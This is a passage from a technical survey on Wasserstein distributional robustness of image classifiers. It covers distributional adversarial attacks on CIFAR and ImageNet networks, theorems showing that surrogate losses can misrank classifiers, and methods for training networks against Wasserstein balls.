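Nobody can compute the worst-case error $R_p(\varepsilon)$ exactly for a large network, because that would require knowing every image's distance to the nearest error. But $R_p(\varepsilon)$ is a maximum over the distributions in the ball, so the error rate under any distribution in the ball is a lower bound on it. An attack is a method for finding a distribution in the ball with a high error rate. One minus that error rate is an upper bound on the robust accuracy.

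An attack can prove that a network is fragile, but a failed attack may have missed the worst distribution. Proving that a network is robust requires a lower bound on its accuracy that holds for every distribution in the ball. The first-order estimates don't provide one, because they can fail at the radii used in practice. If an attack lowers a network's accuracy to 25% and nobody has proved a lower bound, its robust accuracy could be anything from 0 to 25%.

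Pointwise attacks already give a bound for every order, so an attack designed for a finite order is useful only if it lowers accuracy further.

### The Wasserstein gradient attack

Bai and colleagues point out that earlier papers used Wasserstein balls to motivate their training methods but then tested the trained networks with pointwise attacks. Their own attack, published in 2023, repeats the first-order step many times in small increments. Let $g_i$ be the gradient norm of image $i$ at its current position, and $u_i$ the direction in which its loss rises fastest per unit of distance. Every image then moves by

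$$x_i\;\leftarrow\;x_i+\alpha\Big(\frac{g_i}{G_q}\Big)^{q-1}u_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $G_q$ comes from the gradient norms of the whole test set. As in the single step, images with larger gradients move farther at order 2, and at $p=\infty$ the attack is ordinary projected gradient descent.

After a step, the perturbed test set may lie outside the ball. The attack computes

$$d=\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|x_i-x_i^0\|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

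where $x_i^0$ is the original image, and multiplies every displacement by $\varepsilon/d$ to bring the set back. Suppose there are two images, displaced by 0.01 and 0.05, and the radius is 0.03. At order 2, $d$ is 0.036, so both displacements shrink by a factor of 0.83, to 0.0083 and 0.042. A pointwise attack would leave the first alone and cut the second to 0.03.

In principle, $d$ should be the true Wasserstein distance between the two sets, which requires finding the best matching of perturbed images to originals. Bai and colleagues found that this took too much computation, so they paired each image with its own perturbed version. This pairing is one possible transport plan, so the distance it gives is never less than the true one. The attacked distribution therefore stays inside the ball, though the attack may not use the full radius.

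### A loss that ignores existing errors

The choice of loss matters more at finite orders than in pointwise attacks, because images share the budget. Cross-entropy keeps rising as a network becomes more confident in a wrong answer, and its gradient is largest where the network is already wrong. With two classes, its derivative with respect to the difference between the scores has size $1-s$, where $s$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This is 0.01 for an image the network gets right with 99% confidence and 0.99 for one it gets wrong with 99% confidence. If the scores change equally fast for both images, the order-2 attack moves the misclassified one 99 times as far, although this adds no classification errors.

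Bai and colleagues instead modify the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which AutoAttack also uses. Let $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$ be a network's three highest scores for an image. Their rectified version is

$$-\frac{z_{(1)}-z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

if the highest score belongs to the correct label, and zero otherwise. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, a correct answer gives a loss of $-0.5$. The loss rises to zero as the image approaches the decision boundary and stays there once the image has crossed. A misclassified image then has no gradient, and the attack stops pushing it.

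The table gives average accuracies for leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The attacks at order 2 used 50 steps.

| Distance and radius | Pointwise (AutoAttack) | Order 2, cross-entropy | Order 2, DLR | Order 2, rectified DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| Euclidean, 1/2 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

The order-2 robust accuracy can't exceed the pointwise accuracy, so any order-2 figure above AutoAttack's shows only that the order-2 attack failed. With the rectified loss, the order-2 attack lowered accuracy 12 points more than AutoAttack did for pixel changes and 14 points more for Euclidean changes. These were the first measurements of their kind, and later attacks have lowered the accuracies considerably.

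A simple calculation with the published figures shows that the gradient attack was far from the worst case. One of the networks, a ResNet-18 (a residual network with 18 layers), classifies 84.59% of unaltered images correctly. Pointwise attacks reduce this to 72.74% at 4/255 and 55.54% at 8/255. An adversary can therefore turn 11.85% of the images into errors with changes of at most 4/255, and a further 17.2% with changes of at most 8/255. In units of 1/255, doing both uses at most

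$$0.1185\times4^2+0.172\times8^2=12.9$$

of the order-2 budget. A $W_2$ ball of radius 4/255 allows 16, so the robust accuracy at that radius is at most 55.54%. The Wasserstein gradient attack only reduced it to 64.73%.

Part of the reason may be how the attack distributes its budget. It pushes images farther past the boundary than necessary, and when it shrinks all displacements by the same factor, some images that had just crossed can end up back on the original side.

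### An entropy penalty at order 1

*Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2026) describes the same waste of budget at order 1. Its method keeps the surrogate loss and adds a penalty. It treats an image as a fixed amount of brightness spread over its pixels, and a matrix records how much brightness moves from each pixel to every other. The minimum transport cost equals the sum of the absolute changes in pixel values, and its average over all images must stay within the budget. An entropy term favors spreading the moved brightness over many pixels, which discourages extreme changes to any one image.

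The attack alternates between approximating the loss linearly and solving the resulting penalized transport problem. Bertolace and colleagues prove that, if the loss is convex in the image, any limit of these iterations satisfies the first-order optimality conditions. Their result covers linear classifiers with common losses but not deep networks. Even for linear classifiers, the attack may stop at a local optimum, because maximizing a convex function is a nonconvex problem.

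On 1,000 synthetic points in two classes, the version without the penalty pushed already misclassified points to extreme positions, while the penalized one moved points near the boundary just across it. Bertolace and colleagues then attacked linear classifiers that distinguish MNIST digits 0 from 1 or 3 from 8. For the same total change in pixel values, their attack lowered accuracy more than the fast gradient sign method did, especially when the changes were small. The fast gradient sign method is a weak comparison here because it changes every pixel by the same amount, which is efficient when the largest change is limited but wasteful when the total change is limited.

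Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, also move brightness between pixels, but they use the Wasserstein distance to limit how much each image may change. Their attack is pointwise, with an unusual distance between images, so it doesn't search a ball of data distributions.

### Finding errors first and allocating mass afterwards

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, split the attack into two stages. They first search for a misclassified input near each correctly classified image, then decide how much of that image's mass to move there.

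The search starts from the three highest-scoring incorrect labels for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 and ten for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each label, it takes up to 16 steps of size $\varepsilon/4$ in the direction that most quickly raises that label's score relative to the correct one. When a step first produces an error, the search repeatedly halves the segment between the last correct point and the first wrong one. Eight halvings locate the boundary on that segment to within $\varepsilon/1024$. The search keeps the closest error found for any of the labels.

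The second stage is a linear program. Let $w_{i,z}$ be the mass that moves from image $i$, which has weight $p_i$, to a candidate point $z$. The candidates include the image itself, so mass can stay in place. The program is

$$\max_{w\ge0}\ \sum_{i,z}w_{i,z}\,\ell(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_z w_{i,z}=p_i,\qquad\sum_{i,z}w_{i,z}\,d(x_i,z)^p\le\varepsilon^p.$$

With zero-one loss and one error per image, this is the greedy adversary's knapsack problem, except that it uses the distances the search found. These are never shorter than the true distances, so the result is a lower bound on the risk. At $p=\infty$ the images don't share a budget, so the attack moves each image to its worst candidate within $\varepsilon$.

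The linear program can also use points from other attacks. Le and colleagues ran several existing attacks at radii $\varepsilon$ and $4\varepsilon$, then used repeated halving to move each misclassified point back towards the decision boundary. At orders 1 and 2, the halving lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 points, depending on the attack and the dataset. At $p=\infty$, it lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points for the Wasserstein gradient attack and by at most 0.03 for the others. Stopping just past the boundary saves budget that other images can use at orders 1 and 2, but images cannot share budget at $p=\infty$.

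### Measured accuracies at three orders

Le and colleagues measured distance by the largest pixel change. The table gives the lowest accuracy they found for one ResNet-18 on each dataset. They used the full test sets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 5,000 validation images for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Radius | Unaltered images | $p=\infty$ | $p=2$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
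| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

These figures come from different attacks. AutoAttack's points gave the lowest accuracy at $p=\infty$, and the new search gave the lowest at $p=2$. At $p=1$, the new search gave the lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10, and points from the Wasserstein gradient attack gave the lowest on the other two datasets. The new search goes at most $4\varepsilon$ from an image, so it may have found no error for a few images. An image with no error to move to stays where it is, however large the budget.

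Accuracy falls so far at order 1 even though most images don't need to move much beyond the radius. On CIFAR-10, the order-1 attack turns 71.7% of the images into errors. Their average displacement is at most $8/0.717$, or about 11.2, in units of 1/255.

An accuracy of 0.00% means that, up to rounding, the risk is at its maximum. The critical radius at order 1 is therefore at most about 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 network and about 4/255 for the ImageNet network. Order-1 risk at these radii can't distinguish either network from a worse one.

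The order-2 results show how much each change to the attack contributed.

| Attack at order 2 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein gradient attack alone | 46.71% | 14.52% | 15.26% |
| Its points, with mass allocated by the linear program | 31.42% | 8.14% | 8.29% |
| Points from the new search, with the linear program | 25.19% | 4.09% | 2.65% |

The linear program accounts for only part of the improvement from the first row to the second, because the second row also uses points from the larger radius and the halving step. Bai and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 46.58% for the CIFAR-10 network, which is the one in the calculation above. Its measured robust accuracy has since fallen by 21 points, although neither the network nor the threat has changed.

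On a single high-end graphics processor, the new search took 4 minutes for each CIFAR network and 10 minutes for the ImageNet network. The AutoAttack runs took between 45 and 104 minutes.

Across all 18 networks in the study, the new search gave these average accuracies.

| Dataset | Networks | Unaltered images | $p=2$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.5% | 29.52% | 17.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 71.8% | 9.08% | 2.80% |
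| ImageNet | 4 | 69.0% | 17.71% | 8.84% |

The CIFAR-10 averages include one network without robust training, whose accuracy drops to zero at both orders. Without that network, the averages would be 32.8% and 20.0%. The new search gave a lower average than any of the other four attacks in five of the six cases. The exception was CIFAR-100 at order 1, where points from an attack that minimizes the network's margin gave an average of 2.43%.

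Robustness at one order doesn't always carry over to another. Of the six robustly trained wide residual networks for CIFAR-10, one has the lowest pointwise accuracy, 65.84%, but the second-highest accuracy at orders 1 and 2, with 40.76% at order 2. Another has a pointwise accuracy of 71.72% but only 39.47% at order 2. This can happen because only the finite-order risk depends on how close the vulnerable images are to an error. All these figures come from attacks, so a stronger attack could eliminate the gap of about one point at order 2.

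### When a surrogate loss ranks networks in the wrong order

The linear program maximizes the zero-one loss directly. Le and colleagues justify this with two theorems showing that a surrogate loss can rank classifiers in the wrong order even if we could compute its worst-case risk exactly.

The first theorem asks which losses always rank classifiers by their robust accuracy. The ranking has to be right for every finite dataset, every radius and every pair of classifiers. Le and colleagues prove that, at any order $p$, this is true only of losses of the form

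$$\ell=b_y+a\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{wrong prediction}],\qquad a>0,$$

where $b_y$ may depend on the correct label $y$. The adversary can't change labels, so the terms $b_y$ add the same amount to every classifier's risk and don't affect the ranking.

A loss that varies among correct predictions fails because it can favor a classifier that makes more errors. Suppose one of two classifiers for a two-class problem gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 90% of the data and 0.1 on the rest. Its average cross-entropy is 0.24 and its error rate is 10%. The other gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 every time, so it makes no errors, but its average cross-entropy is 0.51. This example involves no adversary, and the same theorem holds at radius zero. Le and colleagues extend the example to positive radii by placing the data points far apart and keeping each classifier's outputs constant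 around every point, so that the adversary can barely change either risk.

The second theorem shows that the misordering can be severe. For every positive radius, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers, one with zero robust error and the other with robust error arbitrarily close to 100%, such that the second has the lower worst-case surrogate risk. This holds for cross-entropy, the DLR loss and the hinge loss, among others.

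The proof for finite $p$ uses a single data point. Suppose there are ten classes and $p=1$. The fragile classifier is almost certain of the correct label everywhere except at one point, a distance of $\varepsilon/0.99$ from the data point. There it gives the correct label a probability of 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51. The adversary has just enough budget to move 99% of the mass to that point, so the robust error is 99%. The worst-case cross-entropy is about 0.71, because the classifier only slightly favors the wrong label. The robust classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.11 everywhere and splits the rest evenly among the other nine. It is always right, but its cross-entropy is 2.21.

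The theorem also covers the ramp loss, which Frank and Niles-Weed proved to be adversarially consistent. The two results are compatible because consistency concerns classifiers whose surrogate risk is close to the minimum, while the robust classifier in a misordered pair can have a surrogate risk far above it.

Both theorems show that misordering is possible, but they don't establish how often it occurs among trained networks. Le and colleagues looked for cases on CIFAR-10 by comparing the ResNet-18 with eight other networks. For each network, they maximized the error rate and the cross-entropy separately over the same candidate points. One of the eight had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 at all three orders.

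Le and colleagues also constructed an extreme case for each of the eight pairs, using a dataset that consists of a single unaltered photograph. One network misclassifies the photograph, while the other classifies it and every candidate point around it correctly, so their errors are 100% and 0%, as in the second theorem. But the first network has the lower worst-case cross-entropy over the candidates. They chose the photographs to produce this result, so it isn't evidence about typical data. The 0% error also covers only the points that the search found, and a stronger search might find an error for that network too.

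A surrogate loss can still guide the search, because its gradient points towards nearby errors, but the theorems are a reason not to use it to allocate the budget or rank the networks.

### Comparing accuracies across orders

The same radius allows much more damage at order 1 than at $p=\infty$, so the further 43-point loss of accuracy in the ResNet-18 results can't be attributed simply to the adversary being distributional. By the earlier calculation for the CIFAR-10 network, the errors caused by a pointwise attack of size 8/255 fit into a $W_2$ ball of radius 3.6/255. At order 1 they need a radius of only $(0.1185\times4+0.172\times8)/255=1.85/255$. The $W_1$ radius in the table is therefore more than four times the radius needed to match the pointwise attack. Comparisons between networks at the same order and radius don't have this problem.

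The finite-order accuracies are probably still too high. At $p=\infty$, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 58.54% under the new search and 55.54% under AutoAttack, so the new search missed an error within 8/255 for at least 3% of the images. Giving the linear program the points from both attacks could lower the accuracies at orders 1 and 2 but not raise them. Le and colleagues report results only for each attack separately.

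The measured risk could also be higher than the risk over real photographs, because the search may count errors on invalid images. Le and colleagues allow inputs to be any vectors of real numbers, and their published search has no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, though their code may add one.

All these balls are centered on a test set rather than on the distribution $P$ that the images come from. For a fixed network, the duality formula expresses the risk as a minimum over $\lambda$ of averages over the data. The expected value of a minimum is never higher than the minimum of the expected values, so on average over random test sets, the risk around the test set is no higher than the risk around $P$. With 10,000 images the difference between the two risks should be small, because $\lambda$ is a single number. But the distance between the test set and $P$ can be large in a space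 with thousands of dimensions, so a ball of radius 8/255 around the test set need not contain $P$.

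## Networks trained against a Wasserstein ball

Training a network against a Wasserstein ball means choosing its weights $\theta$ to minimize the worst-case average of a surrogate loss over the distributions in the ball. An exact method would have to find a worst-case distribution after every change to the weights, which nobody can do for a deep network, so practical methods use an attack instead. A network trained this way may resist that attack but still fail against a stronger one. Most experiments have tested such networks only with pointwise attacks.

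### Training at a fixed price

Sinha and colleagues avoid searching a ball of given radius by fixing the multiplier $\lambda$ from the duality formula in advance. With squared Euclidean distance as the transport cost, they minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{\ell_\theta(x',y)-\lambda\|x'-x\|^2\big\}\Big].$$

The multiplier acts as a price on moving an input. Each training step has three parts:

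1. Draw a training example $(x,y)$.
2. Starting from $x$, use gradient ascent to find an $x'$ with a high loss minus price. In the experiments this takes 15 steps.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss at $x'$.

The weight update treats $x'$ as fixed, although new weights would change which $x'$ is worst. This is valid because the loss minus the penalty for moving the data point has zero gradient in $x'$ at its maximum, so a small shift in $x'$ has no first-order effect. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

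### Why a high price makes the search easy

Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards by at most $L$ in any direction, while the penalty term $-\lambda s^2$ for a move of length $s$ curves downwards by $2\lambda$. If $\lambda>L/2$, their sum is concave and has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find quickly. Sinha and colleagues prove that training then approaches a stationary point at the same rate as ordinary training, apart from an error due to stopping the gradient ascent early.

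The argument needs a smooth network, because no finite $L$ exists at the kinks of a ReLU network. Sinha and colleagues therefore use exponential linear units, a similar activation function without the kink.

A penalty large enough to make the search reliable can also keep the adversary from moving to nearby points with high loss. For the earlier loss $1-\cos(100x)$ with a data point at 0, the curvature reaches 10,000, so $\lambda$ must exceed 5,000. The loss rises to 2 at a distance of 0.031, but the penalty for moving there is at least 4.9, so the adversary leaves the point at 0 and training does not correct the weakness.

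*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is typical of deep networks. The networks' curvature is hard to bound, and a penalty on moving inputs that is large enough to guarantee concavity keeps the perturbed inputs so close to the originals that the robust risk is almost the ordinary risk. At penalties small enough to be useful, the inner problem has many peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one.

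### The radius is an outcome

Fixing the price leaves the radius undetermined. Suppose that, along its gradient, the loss near an input rises by $gs+hs^2/2$ after a move of length $s$, where $g$ is the gradient norm and $h$ the curvature. The loss minus the price is then highest at

$$s=\frac{g}{2\lambda-h}.$$

For example, two equally likely inputs with gradient norms 1 and 3, both with curvature 2, move 0.1 and 0.3 at $\lambda=6$. The root mean square distance is 0.22, and the perturbed data are a worst-case distribution in the $W_2$ ball of that radius. This is because any distribution with a higher loss and no higher transport cost would also have a higher value of loss minus $\lambda$ times transport cost, which the perturbed data already maximize.

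If training then halves both gradients without changing the curvature, the moves shrink to 0.05 and 0.15 and the radius falls to 0.11. Keeping it at 0.22 would require lowering $\lambda$ to 3.5. So the radius depends on the network as well as on $\lambda$, and it changes during training.

### The first experiments

Sinha and colleagues first tested their method on points in the plane, with one class inside a circle, the other outside it, and an empty ring between them. About 70% of the points lay inside, so a worst-case distribution mostly moves inner points outwards, and a robust boundary should leave them more room. With smooth activations, the method produced a symmetric boundary farther out than the one from ordinary training, but with ReLU activations the boundary was lopsided.

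On MNIST, they chose a transport penalty that made the inner problem concave for 98% of the training images. They compared their network with ordinary training and three kinds of pointwise adversarial training, setting the pointwise limit equal to the radius their method had reached. All five networks classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly. Their network had the lowest error against projected gradient descent attacks, whether the size of an attack was measured by Euclidean distance or by the largest change to any pixel. Matching the radii gave their network some advantage, because a $W_2$ adversary is stronger than a pointwise one of the same radius.

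Those attacks were pointwise, but Sinha and colleagues also ran a distributional attack by applying their penalized adversary to the test images. At a given penalty, the adversary moved images much less for their network than for the others, often by orders of magnitude. Short moves indicate small gradients near the data, but they don't give the error rate over a ball of fixed radius, and the experiment didn't compare that rate across networks.

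The advantage disappeared at larger budgets. When Sinha and colleagues halved the penalty for changing the images, the inner problem was no longer concave for over 10% of them, and the methods performed more alike. In another comparison, the other networks were trained against attacks that limited the largest change to any pixel. With a large training budget, the penalty method did better than those networks on unaltered images and under small attacks but worse under large ones, especially when the attack limited the largest pixel change. Sinha and colleagues conclude that with budgets this large their method is a heuristic like the others.

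Later work was less favourable, even on MNIST. In *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) could not get reasonable performance from the penalty method. They also noted that Staib and Jegelka had found it less robust on MNIST than training with projected gradient descent.

Sinha and colleagues also trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart. After each simulated step, an adversary shifted the resulting state towards lower reward, with a larger penalty for larger shifts. They then tested the agent under altered physics, with episodes capped at 400 steps.

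| Environment | Ordinary training, average steps | Penalty training, average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The gains are large, but no adversary chose these environments, and the only comparison was with an ordinary agent.

### Learning the price

Bui and colleagues let training adjust the price, so that the user can choose the budget. For a transport cost $c$ they minimize

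$$\lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{g_\theta(x',x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,x')\big\}\Big]$$

over both the weights and $\lambda\ge0$. If the perturbed images in a batch cost less than $\varepsilon$ on average, the price falls and the next ones can move farther. If they cost more, it rises.

The function $g_\theta$ can depend on both the original and the perturbed image, so the framework includes TRADES, which compares the network's outputs on the two. Formally, each data point contains two copies of the image, and an infinite cost prevents the second copy from moving.

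Standard adversarial training is the special case of Wasserstein robust training in which the transport cost equals the distance for moves up to $\varepsilon$ and is infinite for longer moves. This is the capped adversary from the section on pointwise risk, with a budget large enough for every permitted move. The same cost also recovers standard TRADES and a variant of MART.

For training, Bui and colleagues soften the cap by making the transport cost rise steeply beyond $\varepsilon$ instead of becoming infinite. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for each standard method and its softened version. The largest allowed pixel change is 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100.

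| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 88.9% → 90.0% | 42.5% → 44.8% | 39.3% → 41.9% |
| TRADES | 90.9% → 92.2% | 49.1% → 49.9% | 46.7% → 47.8% |
| MART | 90.6% → 92.3% | 48.2% → 49.1% | 44.8% → 48.5% |

All nine accuracies rose, but each was measured on only 1,000 images, so the CIFAR figures have a standard error of about 1.6 points. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, with a larger network, the gains were 0.5 to 0.9 points.

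The trained adversary could move images by different amounts but barely did so. By the end of training on CIFAR-10, 78% of pixel changes exceeded the limit of 0.031, but none exceeded it by more than 10%. To check whether the larger changes alone explained the gain, Bui and colleagues raised the limit in standard training to 0.034. Accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 46.0% to 46.7%, compared with 48.9% for the softened version. The soft cap therefore seems to help beyond enlarging the perturbations, but this doesn't show that the network resists an adversary that divides a budget very unevenly among images.

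The gains were much larger on MNIST when the attack exceeded the training limit. At a pixel change of 0.4, TRADES had 0.6% accuracy and its softened version had 94.5%. But this comparison used only projected gradient descent, and a stronger attack might reduce the 94.5% considerably.

In a synthetic example, Bui and colleagues trained with a nominal perturbation limit of 1 and tested with a limit of 2. The softened method had 82.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 74.5% for standard training. But the learned penalty on perturbations fell to zero whatever its starting value, so only the number and size of the steps limited the attack used in training. Twenty steps of 0.1 can move a coordinate by 2, the size of the test attack, so part of the advantage may come from training against larger perturbations.

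All of these tests used pointwise attacks. They show that a distributional formulation can improve pointwise robustness, but they do not measure robust accuracy over a $W_1$ or $W_2$ ball.

### Fine-tuning against an order-2 attack

The group that developed the Wasserstein gradient attack later used it for training. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, start from networks that already resist pointwise attacks and train them further. Their objective is a version of TRADES in which the perturbed images come from a $W_2$ ball:

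$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+6\sup_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x'))\big],$$

where CE is cross-entropy and $\pi$ ranges over transport plans within the budget. To find the perturbed images, they use the rectified DLR loss, which spends no budget on images that are already wrong. They use cross-entropy to update the weights, because the rectified loss is flat on those images and gives the network nothing to learn from.

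A $W_2$ attack needs the gradient norms of the whole training set, but each training step uses only a few hundred images. Bai and colleagues estimate the overall root mean square gradient norm from a random tenth of the training set, then give each batch a radius proportional to the batch's own root mean square norm. With an overall radius of 8/255, a batch whose norm is 1.5 times the overall estimate gets a radius of 12/255. The batch attack is weaker than an attack on the whole dataset but stronger than a pointwise attack.

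They fine-tuned five CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench for up to 20 passes through 40,000 original training images. In some runs, they added slight noise to all the weights and trained every layer. In others, they reset the last layer and trained only that layer. The table gives the best result for each network, with both attacks at radius 8/255.

| Data used before fine-tuning | Unaltered images | Pointwise attack | $W_2$ attack |
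|---|---|---|---|
| Original only, TRADES | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| Original only, newer method | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Additional photographs | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 200 passes | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 passes | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

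Accuracy under the $W_2$ attack rose by 1.2 to 9.7 points for all five networks. Pointwise accuracy rose for the two networks that had been trained on only the original images and fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the other three. Bai and colleagues attribute the declines to fine-tuning on far less data than was used in the initial training. They suggest training from scratch against both kinds of attack, but leave this for future work because of the computation required.

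The method is sensitive to its settings. Only one of eight settings improved the $W_2$ accuracy of the network trained with additional photographs. Training all layers of the first synthetic-data network at the higher learning rate reduced its $W_2$ accuracy to about 19% and its ordinary accuracy to 64% or less. Training only the last layer of the TRADES network lowered its $W_2$ accuracy in every run.

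Unlike the earlier training studies on CIFAR-10, this one measured accuracy under a $W_2$ attack. But that attack closely resembles the one used in training, and the fine-tuned networks may keep much less of their gain against Le and colleagues' stronger two-stage search. Bai and colleagues also report no comparison with an equal amount of extra pointwise training, which might explain some of the improvement in the first two networks.

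### Transport wasted by separate searches

When the penalty for moving inputs is fixed, an adversary that maximizes exactly can perturb each input separately. Perturbing inputs separately is less safe with gradient ascent, because each search may stop at a different local maximum. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues show that the perturbed inputs can then be poorly matched to the originals.

In the example, the loss has two hills in the plane, one of height 200 centred at $(6,2)$ and one of height 500 centred at $(-6,-2)$. The penalty is 3 per unit of squared distance. The first input starts at $(-1,1)$ and climbs the lower hill to $(2.17,1.98)$. The second starts at $(1,-1)$ and climbs the higher hill to $(-3.96,-2.00)$. The inputs pass each other horizontally, and swapping their destinations would produce the same perturbed data with a smaller total penalty. The figures below are calculated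 from the published coordinates.

| Plan | Average loss | Average squared distance | Loss minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate searches | 314 | 18.3 | 259 |
| Swap the two destinations | 314 | 14.0 | 272 |
| Send both inputs to the higher hill | 469 | 21.7 | 403 |

The avoidable part of the average squared distance, here 4.3, is known as the Monge gap. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that an adversary with a positive gap falls short of the best loss minus price by at least $\lambda$ times the gap. A best map must therefore have no gap, a property called cyclical monotonicity. For two inputs $a$ and $b$ and a map $T$, this means

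$$\langle T(a)-T(b),\,a-b\rangle\ge0.$$

In the example this product is about $-4.3$. A map without a gap can still be a poor attack. For instance, leaving every input unchanged wastes no transport but does not increase the loss.

The first remedy lets inputs in the same batch share destinations. After some steps of gradient ascent, each original input is reassigned to the perturbed input in the batch that gives it the highest loss minus transport penalty, and gradient ascent continues from there. Several inputs may be assigned to the same destination, which allows the third plan in the table. If the data have a positive density everywhere, the probability that this method comes close to the best attack tends to one as the batch grows. For images with thousands of dimensions, the batch might have to be enormous.

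The second remedy trains another network to perturb all the inputs. This network outputs a single number that is a convex function of the input, and the gradient of that function gives the input's destination. Gradients of convex functions are always cyclically monotone, so whatever the network learns, reassigning the inputs among the same destinations can't reduce the total transport. The network can also perturb new images without a new search.

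### Tests of the two remedies

The main CIFAR-10 comparison uses pointwise attacks with Euclidean radius 0.5. The corruption column averages accuracy over 15 kinds of noise, blur and other damage at five severity levels.

| Training method | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Corruptions | Monge gap | Training time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12% | 0.20% | 81.92% | – | – |
| Pointwise adversarial | 90.05% | 50.26% | 79.89% | 0.0008 | 659 |
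| Fixed price, separate searches | 90.08% | 48.86% | 79.20% | 0.0008 | 1,320 |
| Sinkhorn | 90.00% | 49.61% | 79.41% | 0.0014 | 6,241 |
| Sinkhorn with particle flow | 91.03% | 50.37% | 81.10% | 0.0056 | 6,396 |
| Unrestricted neural map | 89.46% | 44.27% | 77.26% | 0.0033 | 11,051 |
| Shared destinations | 91.39% | 54.47% | 83.23% | 0.0005 | 3,612 |
| Gradient of a convex network | 91.41% | 57.71% | 82.77% | 0.0000001 | 4,037 |

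Both remedies improved accuracy under attack compared with separate searches, by 5.6 and 8.9 points, and were more accurate on unaltered images than the other robust methods. Training with either remedy took about three times as long as training with separate searches.

It is less clear that avoiding wasted transport caused the gains. Swapping destinations can save transport only if some input moves more than half the distance to another input. For moves of 0.5, the size of the test attack, two photographs would have to be less than 1 apart. They would then typically differ by under 5 grey levels in each of their 3,072 pixel values, making them almost duplicates. The measured waste is also small, since a gap of 0.0008 is about 0.3% of the squared distance for a move of 0.5. Among the other methods, the one with the largest gap was slightly more accurate under attack than the one with the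 smallest. The new adversaries may help for another reason, such as applying one smooth map to all images.

All the accuracies under AutoAttack are well below the 75.78% average for leading RobustBench networks at the same Euclidean radius. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues were not trying to set a record and left out the extra techniques that leading networks use, so the gains may not carry over to those networks. The table includes no distributional attacks, even though the training objective is distributional.

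Ordinary training remained best on two newer sets of test photographs, which differ from the original data but have no artificial damage. It scored 87.1% and 83.1%, compared with 82.6% and 80.1% for the convex-network adversary. Training against the worst nearby distribution therefore did not help with these natural changes.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also returned to the cart and pole, using an adversary that changed the pole's mass and length during training. The tests included heavier and shorter poles and stronger gravity. The convex-network adversary produced the longest episodes in every environment, and shared destinations came second. Sharing can help more here because there are only two uncertain quantities and the training samples lie close together. As in the 2017 experiment, the tests used fixed environments instead of a worst-case distribution.

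### The cost in ordinary accuracy

All five fine-tuned networks lost 1.0 to 3.6 points of accuracy on unaltered images. Limited data may explain part of this loss, but *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) shows that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can remain even with unlimited data and computation.

Their simplest case is linear regression, which predicts a number $y$ by $x^\top\theta$ and uses the squared error as the loss. Moving an input a distance $s$ along $\theta$ changes the prediction by $s\|\theta\|$, and the adversary does best by making $s$ proportional to the size of the existing error. For a $W_2$ ball with Euclidean distance, this gives

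$$R_2(\varepsilon)=\big(\sqrt{R}+\varepsilon\|\theta\|\big)^2.$$

Large weights therefore make a model vulnerable even if it predicts well.

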